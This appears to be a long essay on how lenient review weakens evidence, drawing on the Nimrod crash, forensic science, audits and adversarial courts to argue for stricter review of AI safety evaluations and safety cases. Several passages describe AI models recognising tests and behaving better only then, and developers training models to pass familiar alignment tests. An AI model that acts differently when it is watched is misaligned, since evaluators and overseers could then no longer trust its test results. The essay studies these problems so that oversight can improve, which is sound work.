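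The manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced the first two parts of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's project team produced the third. QinetiQ, a technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE replied that nobody would ever conclusively determine the cause of the accident.

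BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer how much work remained. The inquiry's summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The ministry and QinetiQ could have found the unfinished work by reading BAE's reports carefully. But the ministry accepted them with little challenge, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts, and neither organisation asked what Haddon-Cave called "some intelligent questions".

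On paper, the Nimrod had plenty of review. It had a customer with a safety plan, an outside adviser and a long document. Having several checkers may even have made matters worse, because each could assume that another had read the reports, just as some members of Li's committee leave the research to their colleagues. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists other faults that Haddon-Cave saw in safety cases, including audits that tended to examine how people had produced the safety case rather than its content. A reviewer of AI evaluations could make the same mistake by confirming that a developer had followed its own policy without asking whether the tests were any good.

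The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A good record is evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the risk of fire were one in 10,000 per flight, a fleet would still have about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 flights without one. A record is also less relevant after the design changes, and one of the Nimrod's fire hazards came from a modification for refuelling in the air. AI developers could make the same mistake by treating months of uneventful public use of one model as evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

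Savings targets and reorganisation imposed from above contributed to the failure. The inquiry's *XV230 Chapter 13* describes how they made safety a lower priority for the ministry while the ageing Nimrod needed more attention. According to a statement by Haddon-Cave, the government later accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases.

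The Nimrod crash helps show how a review can fail, but it is weaker evidence of how often reviews fail, and nobody can calculate from one crash how much lenient review raises the risk. Inquiries look at safety cases after something has gone wrong, and equally bad ones may exist for aircraft that never had an accident.

### Forensic methods in court

American courts accepted comparisons of fingerprints, hair and bite marks for decades before anyone had properly measured how often the examiners were wrong. Judges relied instead on earlier court decisions and the examiners' experience. Because the courts didn't require measured error rates, forensic laboratories had little reason to pay for studies that might embarrass them. Defence lawyers could cross-examine the examiners or call opposing experts, but this didn't produce the studies either.

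In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the National Academy of Sciences found that DNA analysis was the only forensic method that rigorous research had shown to reliably connect evidence to a particular person. The other methods may have been useful, but nobody knew how good most of them were.

In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), President Obama's science advisers argued that no amount of experience or professional agreement could substitute for a measured error rate. They wanted "black-box" studies, in which researchers give examiners many samples from known sources and count the mistakes. Fingerprint comparison had passed this test, but the advisers calculated that false matches could be as frequent as one in 306 based on one study and one in 18 based on another. They found only one suitable study of matching bullets and cartridge cases to guns, and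 thought bite-mark analysis was so poor that it probably wasn't worth trying to improve.

The first of the large fingerprint studies appeared in 2011, about a century after American courts began to accept fingerprints and two years after the academy's criticism. The timing fits the idea that researchers produce better evidence when somebody insists on it. But people had already called for research after the FBI wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint, and we can't tell from the record how much the study owed to that error and how much to the academy's criticism.

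Hair comparison is the clearest example of examiners overstating a result. In 2015 the FBI published early findings from a review of its examiners' past testimony, conducted with the Justice Department and two groups that represent defendants. The review had looked at 268 trials in which prosecutors used hair evidence against the defendant, and examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in 257 of them (96%). At least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and the examiners' testimony contained errors in 33 of those cases.

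The 257 people were not necessarily innocent, because many of the trials involved other evidence and the review assessed what examiners claimed, not whether the hairs matched. An earlier FBI study used DNA to recheck 80 apparent matches and found that 9, or 11%, paired hairs from different people. So the method had some value, but much less than jurors would have thought after an examiner implied that a hair must have come from the defendant.

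### How AI testing differs

These fields differ from AI testing, and from each other, in ways that affect how much their results can tell an AI reviewer.

| Field | Form of leniency | Can anyone find out the truth later? | Cases studied | Does the subject react to the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits | Plants hired the auditors, and few people checked them | Yes, by measuring again | 473 plants | Plants can run more cleanly that day |
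| Company audits | No public inspection of auditors | Often, when errors or bankruptcies emerge | Many companies | Companies can adjust their accounts |
| Vehicle tests | Garages passed faulty cars to keep customers | Yes, by testing again | 28 million tests | Usually not, though mechanics can interfere |
| Nimrod | Checkers didn't read or question the evidence | Partly, after the crash | One aircraft | No |
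| Forensic science | Courts didn't require error rates | Sometimes, through DNA | 268 trials in the hair review | No |
| AI evaluations | All of these are possible | Often not | A few leading developers | Developers and models both can |

The findings about the checkers probably carry over best to AI evaluation, because checkers' incentives don't depend much on what they are checking. A pollution auditor who skips a measurement and an AI evaluator who skips a week of elicitation save money in much the same way, and both can consider whether anyone will find out.

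Inaccurate reports are harder to catch in AI. When the engineering college measured the same chimney ten days later, its reading was close enough to the truth to expose a false report, but repeating an AI test may only reproduce the original mistake. AI reviewers could instead borrow the black-box method from forensic science. They could train some models to have a known dangerous ability and hide it, mix them with harmless models, and count how many each evaluator catches. This would measure the evaluator's skill, although a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally.

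There are too few AI developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment, but researchers could randomise evaluations instead of companies. Suppose rechecks reduce the share of careless evaluations from 30% to 10%. With ten evaluations in each group, researchers would expect three careless ones without rechecks and one with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 in each group, they would expect 60 and 20, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Developers and evaluators together may run enough evaluations for this, if they agreed to have them rechecked. Assigning evaluators at random would be more difficult. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year, whereas only METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic.

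Unannounced checks may also work less well on AI. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. The colleges avoided this problem by visiting unannounced. But a model may recognise a test from its contents, even if its developer had no warning. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. For AI, the equivalent would be monitoring what models do in real use, which usually only the developer can see.

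## Where the comparison with adversarial court proceedings fails

If judges accept weak evidence, police and lawyers have less reason to prepare strong evidence. American forensic laboratories went for decades without measuring their error rates, and the courts didn't make them. An AI evaluator whose reviewer accepts almost anything should become careless for the same reason.

The comparison is right about that incentive, but courts have several ways to improve evidence besides a strict judge, and AI evaluation lacks most of them. Lenient review can therefore do more damage than lenient judging, and making review stricter may not help as much as it would in court.

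### What improves evidence in court

Courts have to balance the truth against the rights of the parties and the need to finish the case, so they don't use the best method of finding facts, according to *Understanding Legal Argument (2)* (2022), a blog post on legal reasoning. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, each side's lawyers look for evidence that helps their client and dismiss evidence that doesn't. The usual defence of this system is that the truth may emerge from two biased accounts. In France, by contrast, judges question the witnesses and help to investigate the facts.

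A lawyer in an adversarial trial has to expect her opponent to attack any weak evidence she submits, and the court gives the opponent the means to do it.

| | In court | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Someone who loses if the evidence stands | Usually nobody |
| Documents | The court can order disclosure | The developer mostly decides |
| Questioning | Opposing lawyers cross-examine witnesses | Interviews, if the developer agrees |
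| Rules of evidence | The judge can exclude unreliable material | Few rules, mostly voluntary |
| Judge | Neither side picks one | The developer usually picks the reviewer |
| Outcome | A binding verdict, with a right to appeal | Usually a published opinion |

Appeals improve evidence less than one might expect, because appeal courts rarely reconsider the facts. The opposing party probably does the most to improve it, since even a judge who is ready to accept a fingerprint examiner's conclusion may have to hear a rival expert dispute it.

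### Why opponents help

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study when competition between opponents can make up for a weak judge. In their model, people who want to influence a decision can hide facts but can't falsify them. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what there is to find out, and what each party wants, may not need the parties to compete, because she can treat silence as a bad sign, as the reviewer did in the earlier example of three developers' security scores.

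A naive decision-maker learns only what somebody tells her. Competition between the parties isn't generally enough to inform her, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because every important fact then helps one of them, who has a reason to disclose it. Reviewers of AI evaluations may be sceptical, but they often don't know which tests a developer ran, so they could also benefit from this kind of competition.

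An opponent would also defeat the prosecutor's strategy in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, in which the judge convicts 60% of defendants although only 30% are guilty. A defendant with an incriminating result is certain to be convicted but has a 50% chance of being innocent. A defence lawyer who could then order a perfect investigation would raise her client's chance of acquittal from zero to 50%. If every defence lawyer did so, the judge would convict only the guilty.

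Investigation takes no effort in that example. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how to get people to investigate when it takes effort and nobody can see how hard they tried. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain and extend their reasoning. The decision-maker can't tie pay to effort or to the evidence itself, so she has to tie it to her final decision. But if an investigator finds evidence both for and against a change, the two cancel out, and he earns no more than if he had found nothing.

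Suppose one investigator can search for reasons to tighten the restrictions on an AI model and for reasons to loosen them. Each search costs $10,000 and has a 40% chance of finding something. The investigator gets a reward only if the restrictions change, which happens when all the evidence points one way. One search gives a 40% chance of the reward. Doing both raises the chance only to 48%, because findings on both sides cancel out. The reward would have to be at least $125,000 to make the second search worthwhile.

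The decision-maker could instead hire an advocate for each side and reward whoever gets the decision they argued for. If both search, each has a 24% chance of winning, so a reward of about $42,000 is enough to make searching worthwhile. The decision-maker then pays an average of $20,000 for the two searches, compared with $60,000 for the single investigator. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no reward could persuade a single investigator to do both.

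This is a good reason to be wary of asking one evaluator to look equally hard for evidence of danger and evidence of safety. But the model assumes that investigators care only about pay, that their pay depends on the decision, and that nobody can forge or conceal what they find. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. The pollution audits in Gujarat also improved greatly without an opposing advocate, because someone could easily measure the same chimney again. Opposing advocates matter more when rechecking is difficult, as it often is in AI.

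### Nobody gains by exposing a weak test

An opponent can make a developer work hard even if the reviewer is very lenient. Suppose the reviewer approves every model unless someone produces evidence of danger that the developer can't rebut with good evidence of safety. If nobody is looking for danger, the developer gains nothing by testing. But if a critic has a 40% chance of finding such evidence, and the developer's testing has a 40% chance of providing a rebuttal, the testing will save the release 16% of the time. If the release is worth $10 million, the testing is worth $1.6 million.

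In court, the opposing side may catch what the judge misses. AI evaluation seldom has such a critic, so a lenient reviewer does more harm there. A rival developer might gain by exposing a weak test, but it would invite the same scrutiny of its own tests. The people a dangerous model would harm have the most at stake, but they are scattered and most don't know they would be harmed. Zach Stein-Perlman and Zvi Mowshowitz have criticised developers' reports in detail, although they have had to work mainly from what the developers published.

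Evaluators also usually work with the developer's consent, whereas a prosecutor doesn't need the defendant's permission to continue a case. This makes it harder for evaluators to be strict, but it can also encourage developers to share information. OpenAI's researchers were forthcoming with the people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic volunteered to METR that one of its experiments had problems. A company facing an opponent intent on winning would probably have its lawyers check every answer, so fully adversarial evaluators might learn less even if they asked harder questions.

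### Documents and money

A court can order a party to hand over documents, but an AI evaluator usually can't unless a law or contract provides for it. If a lenient judge accepts a weak report, the opponent may at least have obtained the records that show its flaws, whereas a lenient reviewer of an AI evaluation may see only the records the developer selected.

In practice, courts are often reluctant to order disclosure when software is involved. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examined disputes over TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly DNA evidence links a person to a crime. Courts declined to order the release of its source code in 21 of the 24 cases where people had asked for it.

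In one of these cases, in California, the court thought the defence could learn enough from patents, published articles and existing validation studies. Much of that evidence came from the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution. A New Jersey court later disagreed and granted access, noting that he had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The defence could point to a similar program that overestimated the likelihood of guilt because of a design choice missing from its documentation. Outsiders found that choice in the source code, which they had only because a judge had ordered its release in an earlier case.

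Cen and her co-authors describe a Catch-22 in which people must show why they need evidence before they can get it, but need the evidence to show why. AI evaluators can face the same problem, since it's hard to justify asking for a record without knowing that it exists. One way around this is to accept a different kind of access. Cen and colleagues argue that someone with enough computing power may be able to learn as much from querying a model and reading its logs as from seeing its internals. This would suit developers whose main worry is that outsiders will learn how they build their models.

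An opponent also needs money and expertise to challenge evidence. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) discusses American employment discrimination cases, in which a worker may have to prove that the employer could have used a less discriminatory model. The worker usually has fewer resources than the employer and knows much less about the model. Weak evidence can stand even if the judge is strict, because the worker cannot afford to show what is wrong with it. A small charity arguing with an AI developer would have the same difficulty.

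Most lawsuits also end before trial, so no judge or jury weighs the evidence. The parties still have some incentive to prepare, because they settle according to what they think would happen in court. If a claim is worth $1 million and has a 60% chance of success, the plaintiff might settle for about $600,000. If weak evidence lowers the chance to 40%, the settlement should fall to about $400,000, provided the defendant can see the weakness.

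Anthropic corrected many faults before METR's reviews of it came out, probably in part because publication of those faults would have been embarrassing. This pressure depends on the reviewer being able to publish, whereas trials are mostly public anyway.

### Verdicts and continuing risks

Developers usually choose their reviewers, so lenient reviewers may get more invitations, much as New York garages that were lenient in vehicle inspections kept more customers. In court, neither side chooses the judge, so a judge doesn't attract more cases by being lenient.

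A reviewer's verdict also seldom binds anyone, whereas a side with weak evidence in court may lose the whole case. In the earlier example of skipped elicitation, the developer saved $200,000 but lost $2 million if the reviewer noticed. Suppose the reviewer can't delay the release and can only cause embarrassment that costs the developer $100,000. Skipping elicitation would then save the developer at least $100,000 even if the reviewer were certain to notice, so replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one would make no difference to a developer who cared only about money.

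Most trials are about past events, which later developments can't change, but a model can become more dangerous after its review because someone gives it better tools or finds a new use for it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a safety case for a limited period, in which the chance of a catastrophe must stay below a threshold such as 0.1%. If the risk is 0.1% per period and a reviewer keeps renewing the approval without asking for new evidence, the total risk over eight periods will be about 0.8%.

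One recommendation is to monitor continuously and withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates the safety case. Lenience at the first review does less harm under this approach than when everyone treats the first approval as final, because a reviewer can reverse an approval more easily than a court can retry a person it has acquitted.

The relevant evidence is also spread among several organisations. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that a developer can describe its tests in detail but needs the companies that use its model to report failures the tests didn't represent. Independent evaluators can test the model in both settings, but can't tell from its public name how the developer built it or how a particular customer uses it. A reviewer who accepts the developer's evidence alone may be judging good work that covers only part of the problem.

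### Models that react to the test

A trial concerns events that happened before it began, so a defendant's good behaviour in court can't change them. When an evaluator tests a model for deception, however, the main evidence is often the model's behaviour during the test, which may change if the model recognises that it is being tested. More realistic tests would help, but they are expensive, and a lenient reviewer gives evaluators little reason to run them.

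Unlike a court, which judges a past event, a reviewer who demands stronger evidence can change the model being judged. If a reviewer insists on a near-perfect score on a familiar alignment test, the developer may train the model until it gets one. The model may then have learned to behave well only when it recognises that kind of test, which would leave the reviewer with less evidence than before.

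Reviewers should therefore be strict about how realistic a test was and what training the model had before it, and more forgiving about the score. A few honestly reported failures on a realistic test could be more useful than a perfect score on an obviously artificial one.

### Who loses when the evidence settles nothing

Criminal courts and safety reviews should treat doubt differently. Most people think it is much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Suppose it is ten times worse, and let p be the chance that the defendant is guilty. Convicting does less expected harm than acquitting only if

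10 × (1 − p) < p

which means that p has to be above 10/11, or 91%. Courts don't use a number, and *Understanding Legal Argument (2)* notes that some people might take "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean 75% and others more than 90%.

Now suppose that releasing a dangerous AI model is 99 times worse than holding back a safe one, and let d be the chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing it does less expected harm than holding it back only if

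99 × d < 1 − d

which means that d has to be below 1%. If the chance were 30%, a criminal court would let the defendant go, but a safety reviewer should refuse to approve the model. The figure of 99 is open to argument, and would be far too high for a small update to a model that is already in use. But for serious dangers the balance clearly tips towards caution.

The developer in a safety review is in the prosecutor's position, because it has the burden of proof. In a safety case, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it, the system is assumed unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Weak forensic evidence helped prosecutors meet their burden of proof, and weak evaluations can help developers meet theirs, so putting the burden on the developer achieves little if the reviewer is easily convinced.

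One campaigner for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, argues that evaluations have shifted the burden of proof away from developers. Leading experts warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to make advanced AI safe. The campaigner thinks companies should have to stop until they can prove that their work won't kill everyone. Evaluators instead let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, which leaves charities and government agencies to prove the danger. Evaluations also can't establish that a model is safe, and the campaigner knew of no external evaluation that had forced a company to do anything. On this view, evaluations take money and attention away from efforts to pass laws that would stop dangerous development.

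Defenders of evaluations reply that evaluators didn't put the burden of persuading legislators on the public, because companies in common-law countries were already generally free to do whatever the law didn't forbid. Some AI laws do exist, and one defender believes that evaluators helped to get them passed. Legislators may also find it easier to require testing when organisations can already do it. The same defender compares AI with medicine. The US government didn't require drug companies to prove that their products worked until 1962, and that requirement followed a public outcry over a disaster and built on earlier laws.

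The defenders are right about the law, but evaluators can still shift the burden of proof in practice, even when they mean to do the opposite. In its May review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because of METR's own tests, so an outside charity supplied some of the company's proof. A reviewer can avoid this by recommending approval only when the developer's own evidence is good enough.

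It is much harder to judge whether evaluations have delayed stronger laws. Some of the people who worked on them might otherwise have campaigned for a ban, but others might have gone to work for AI companies. One commenter who sympathised with the campaigner worried that people who know little about AI may become complacent about the next model if they are told that the current one can't yet cause a catastrophe. Reviewers can reduce this risk by giving their findings an expiry date.

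### Borrowing the rules of evidence

Evidence law might also help with debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human decides who is right. Its proponents hope that people can judge an argument about a problem they couldn't solve themselves. Courts have long experience of high-stakes arguments before fallible human judges, so one suggestion is to copy some of their rules.

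American federal courts generally admit any evidence that makes an important fact more or less probable, but Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs its value. The designers of an AI debate could train the systems not to use arguments that tend to mislead people, or have a mediator remove those arguments before the human judge sees them.

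One objection is that courts have other goals besides finding the truth, and lawmakers may be wrong about which evidence misleads people. The person who suggested the idea replied that other parts of the law serve most of those goals, and that the rules of evidence mostly aim at the truth, with exceptions such as the rule that keeps conversations with a lawyer private. A bigger worry is that the rules developed in response to mistakes that human lawyers can exploit, and a capable AI system may find ways to mislead people that no lawyer has thought of.

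Some of these rules would also be useful in reviewing evaluations. Courts restrict hearsay, which is testimony about what someone else said. After surveying 16 employees, Anthropic held follow-up conversations, but METR saw only the company's summaries of them. A reviewer needn't exclude such evidence, as a court might, but should give it less weight and ask to speak to the employees. Courts can also refuse evidence that repeats what they have already heard, and a reviewer who receives hundreds of pages from a developer could reasonably ask for the twenty most relevant.

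### Rival evaluators

The most obvious substitute for an opponent is a second evaluator who can expose the first one's mistakes. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that whether this works depends on what each party can test. In the paper's example, two companies sell drugs, each with a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half of customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy one only if it will probably work well for them.

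Two drug companies each sell to 25% of customers if neither publishes any test results, and to 34% if both do. But if only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, so neither publishes. The outcome can be very different if each company can also test the other's drug, because each then wants to expose its rival, and customers can end up learning everything.

Competition can't reduce the information people get, whatever the parties want, if each party could supply as much information alone as all of them could together. AI evaluators are far from meeting this condition, since a rival with access only to the public model couldn't check most of METR's findings at Anthropic. The evaluators' letter asks developers to admit several organisations, and this result suggests that those organisations would need roughly equal access.

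The theorem also assumes that tests cost nothing. Real tests are expensive, so two evaluators who both want the public to be well informed may each leave the work to the other. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosure is costly, extra informants can leave a decision-maker worse off, because each informant reveals less if the others reveal more. When hiding or falsifying information is costly instead, more openness from one informant can encourage more from the rest. Rival evaluators would therefore probably be more useful if there were a penalty for withholding results.

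### Paid critics

A developer or regulator could instead pay someone to argue against the safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider "risk cases" alongside safety cases, an approach they compare to putting advanced AI on trial. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that a developer appoint internal challengers, experts who look for flaws in the safety case and had no part in building it. It also describes how external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch a missile by accident. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' mindset, since they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

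An internal challenger would have the same conflict of interest as a developer's own testers, so an outsider would probably be a better choice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which concerns an argument that a model isn't capable of secretly working against its developer, describes how an outside team could do the job. Each member first reviews the safety case alone, to avoid groupthink, and then the members take on separate tasks, such as checking the literature it cites.

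The critic should probably start after the developer has finished. Beniers and colleagues show that when two advocates search at the same time, one may stop searching after hearing that the other has found something. If they take turns, the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward according to what the first one found. This keeps the second advocate searching and costs less. But taking turns is slower, and a deadline like SecureBio's four days with Astra would leave a critic almost no time to respond to a finished safety case.

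### Advocates who distort the evidence

Paying people to take sides also gives them a reason to mislead. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion. The more they disagree, the harder the adviser works to find evidence, but the less of it the adviser reveals. A critic who is convinced that a model is dangerous may therefore investigate it thoroughly but summarise the results selectively. A reviewer could still benefit from the critic's effort by insisting on every transcript, including those that make the model look safe.

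Experience can discourage distortion too. In *A Theory of Advocates*, each time a planner consults a biased adviser, she learns how accurate the adviser has been, which gives the adviser some reason to be honest. This would work slowly for warnings about rare disasters. If a critic puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the critic was exaggerating.

A careless reviewer would make the problem worse. Suppose a critic earns $50,000 for each serious flaw the reviewer accepts, and a spurious objection takes $1,000 worth of time to write. If the reviewer accepts 5% of spurious objections, each one earns the critic $2,500 on average, so the critic will write as many as possible. If the reviewer accepts only 1%, each one earns $500 on average and isn't worth writing. Milgrom and Roberts similarly conclude that when the parties' interests are less directly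 opposed, good decisions require both competition and a sceptical decision-maker, so a paid critic can't replace a strict reviewer.

### Published dissent and the science court

Publishing disagreements would take far fewer resources. Appeal judges who disagree with a ruling can often publish their reasons, and evaluators could do the same. METR's team disagreed on some points about how fast Anthropic was progressing, and readers learn more from two estimates with reasons than from one compromise. Published dissent would also make it harder for a developer or a senior colleague to soften a report unnoticed. But it works only if the dissenters have seen the evidence and can speak without losing their jobs, and even then nobody has to act on what they write.

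In the 1960s and 1970s, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more formal process, a "science court" in which scientists on opposite sides of a technical dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of impartial scientists. The panel would rule only on the facts and leave policy to elected politicians. This division resembles Buck Shlegeris's distinction between producing facts and analysing them, but the science court would add an opponent.

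An adversarial court for AI evaluations would be too slow to review every model, and without the power to demand documents it would see mostly what the developer chose to provide. It would also struggle with questions that mix facts and values, such as whether a risk is acceptably low. It could do better with a narrow dispute, like the one over whether Anthropic had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Ajeya Cotra and someone from the company could each argue their case before experts whom neither side had chosen and who could see the redacted evidence.
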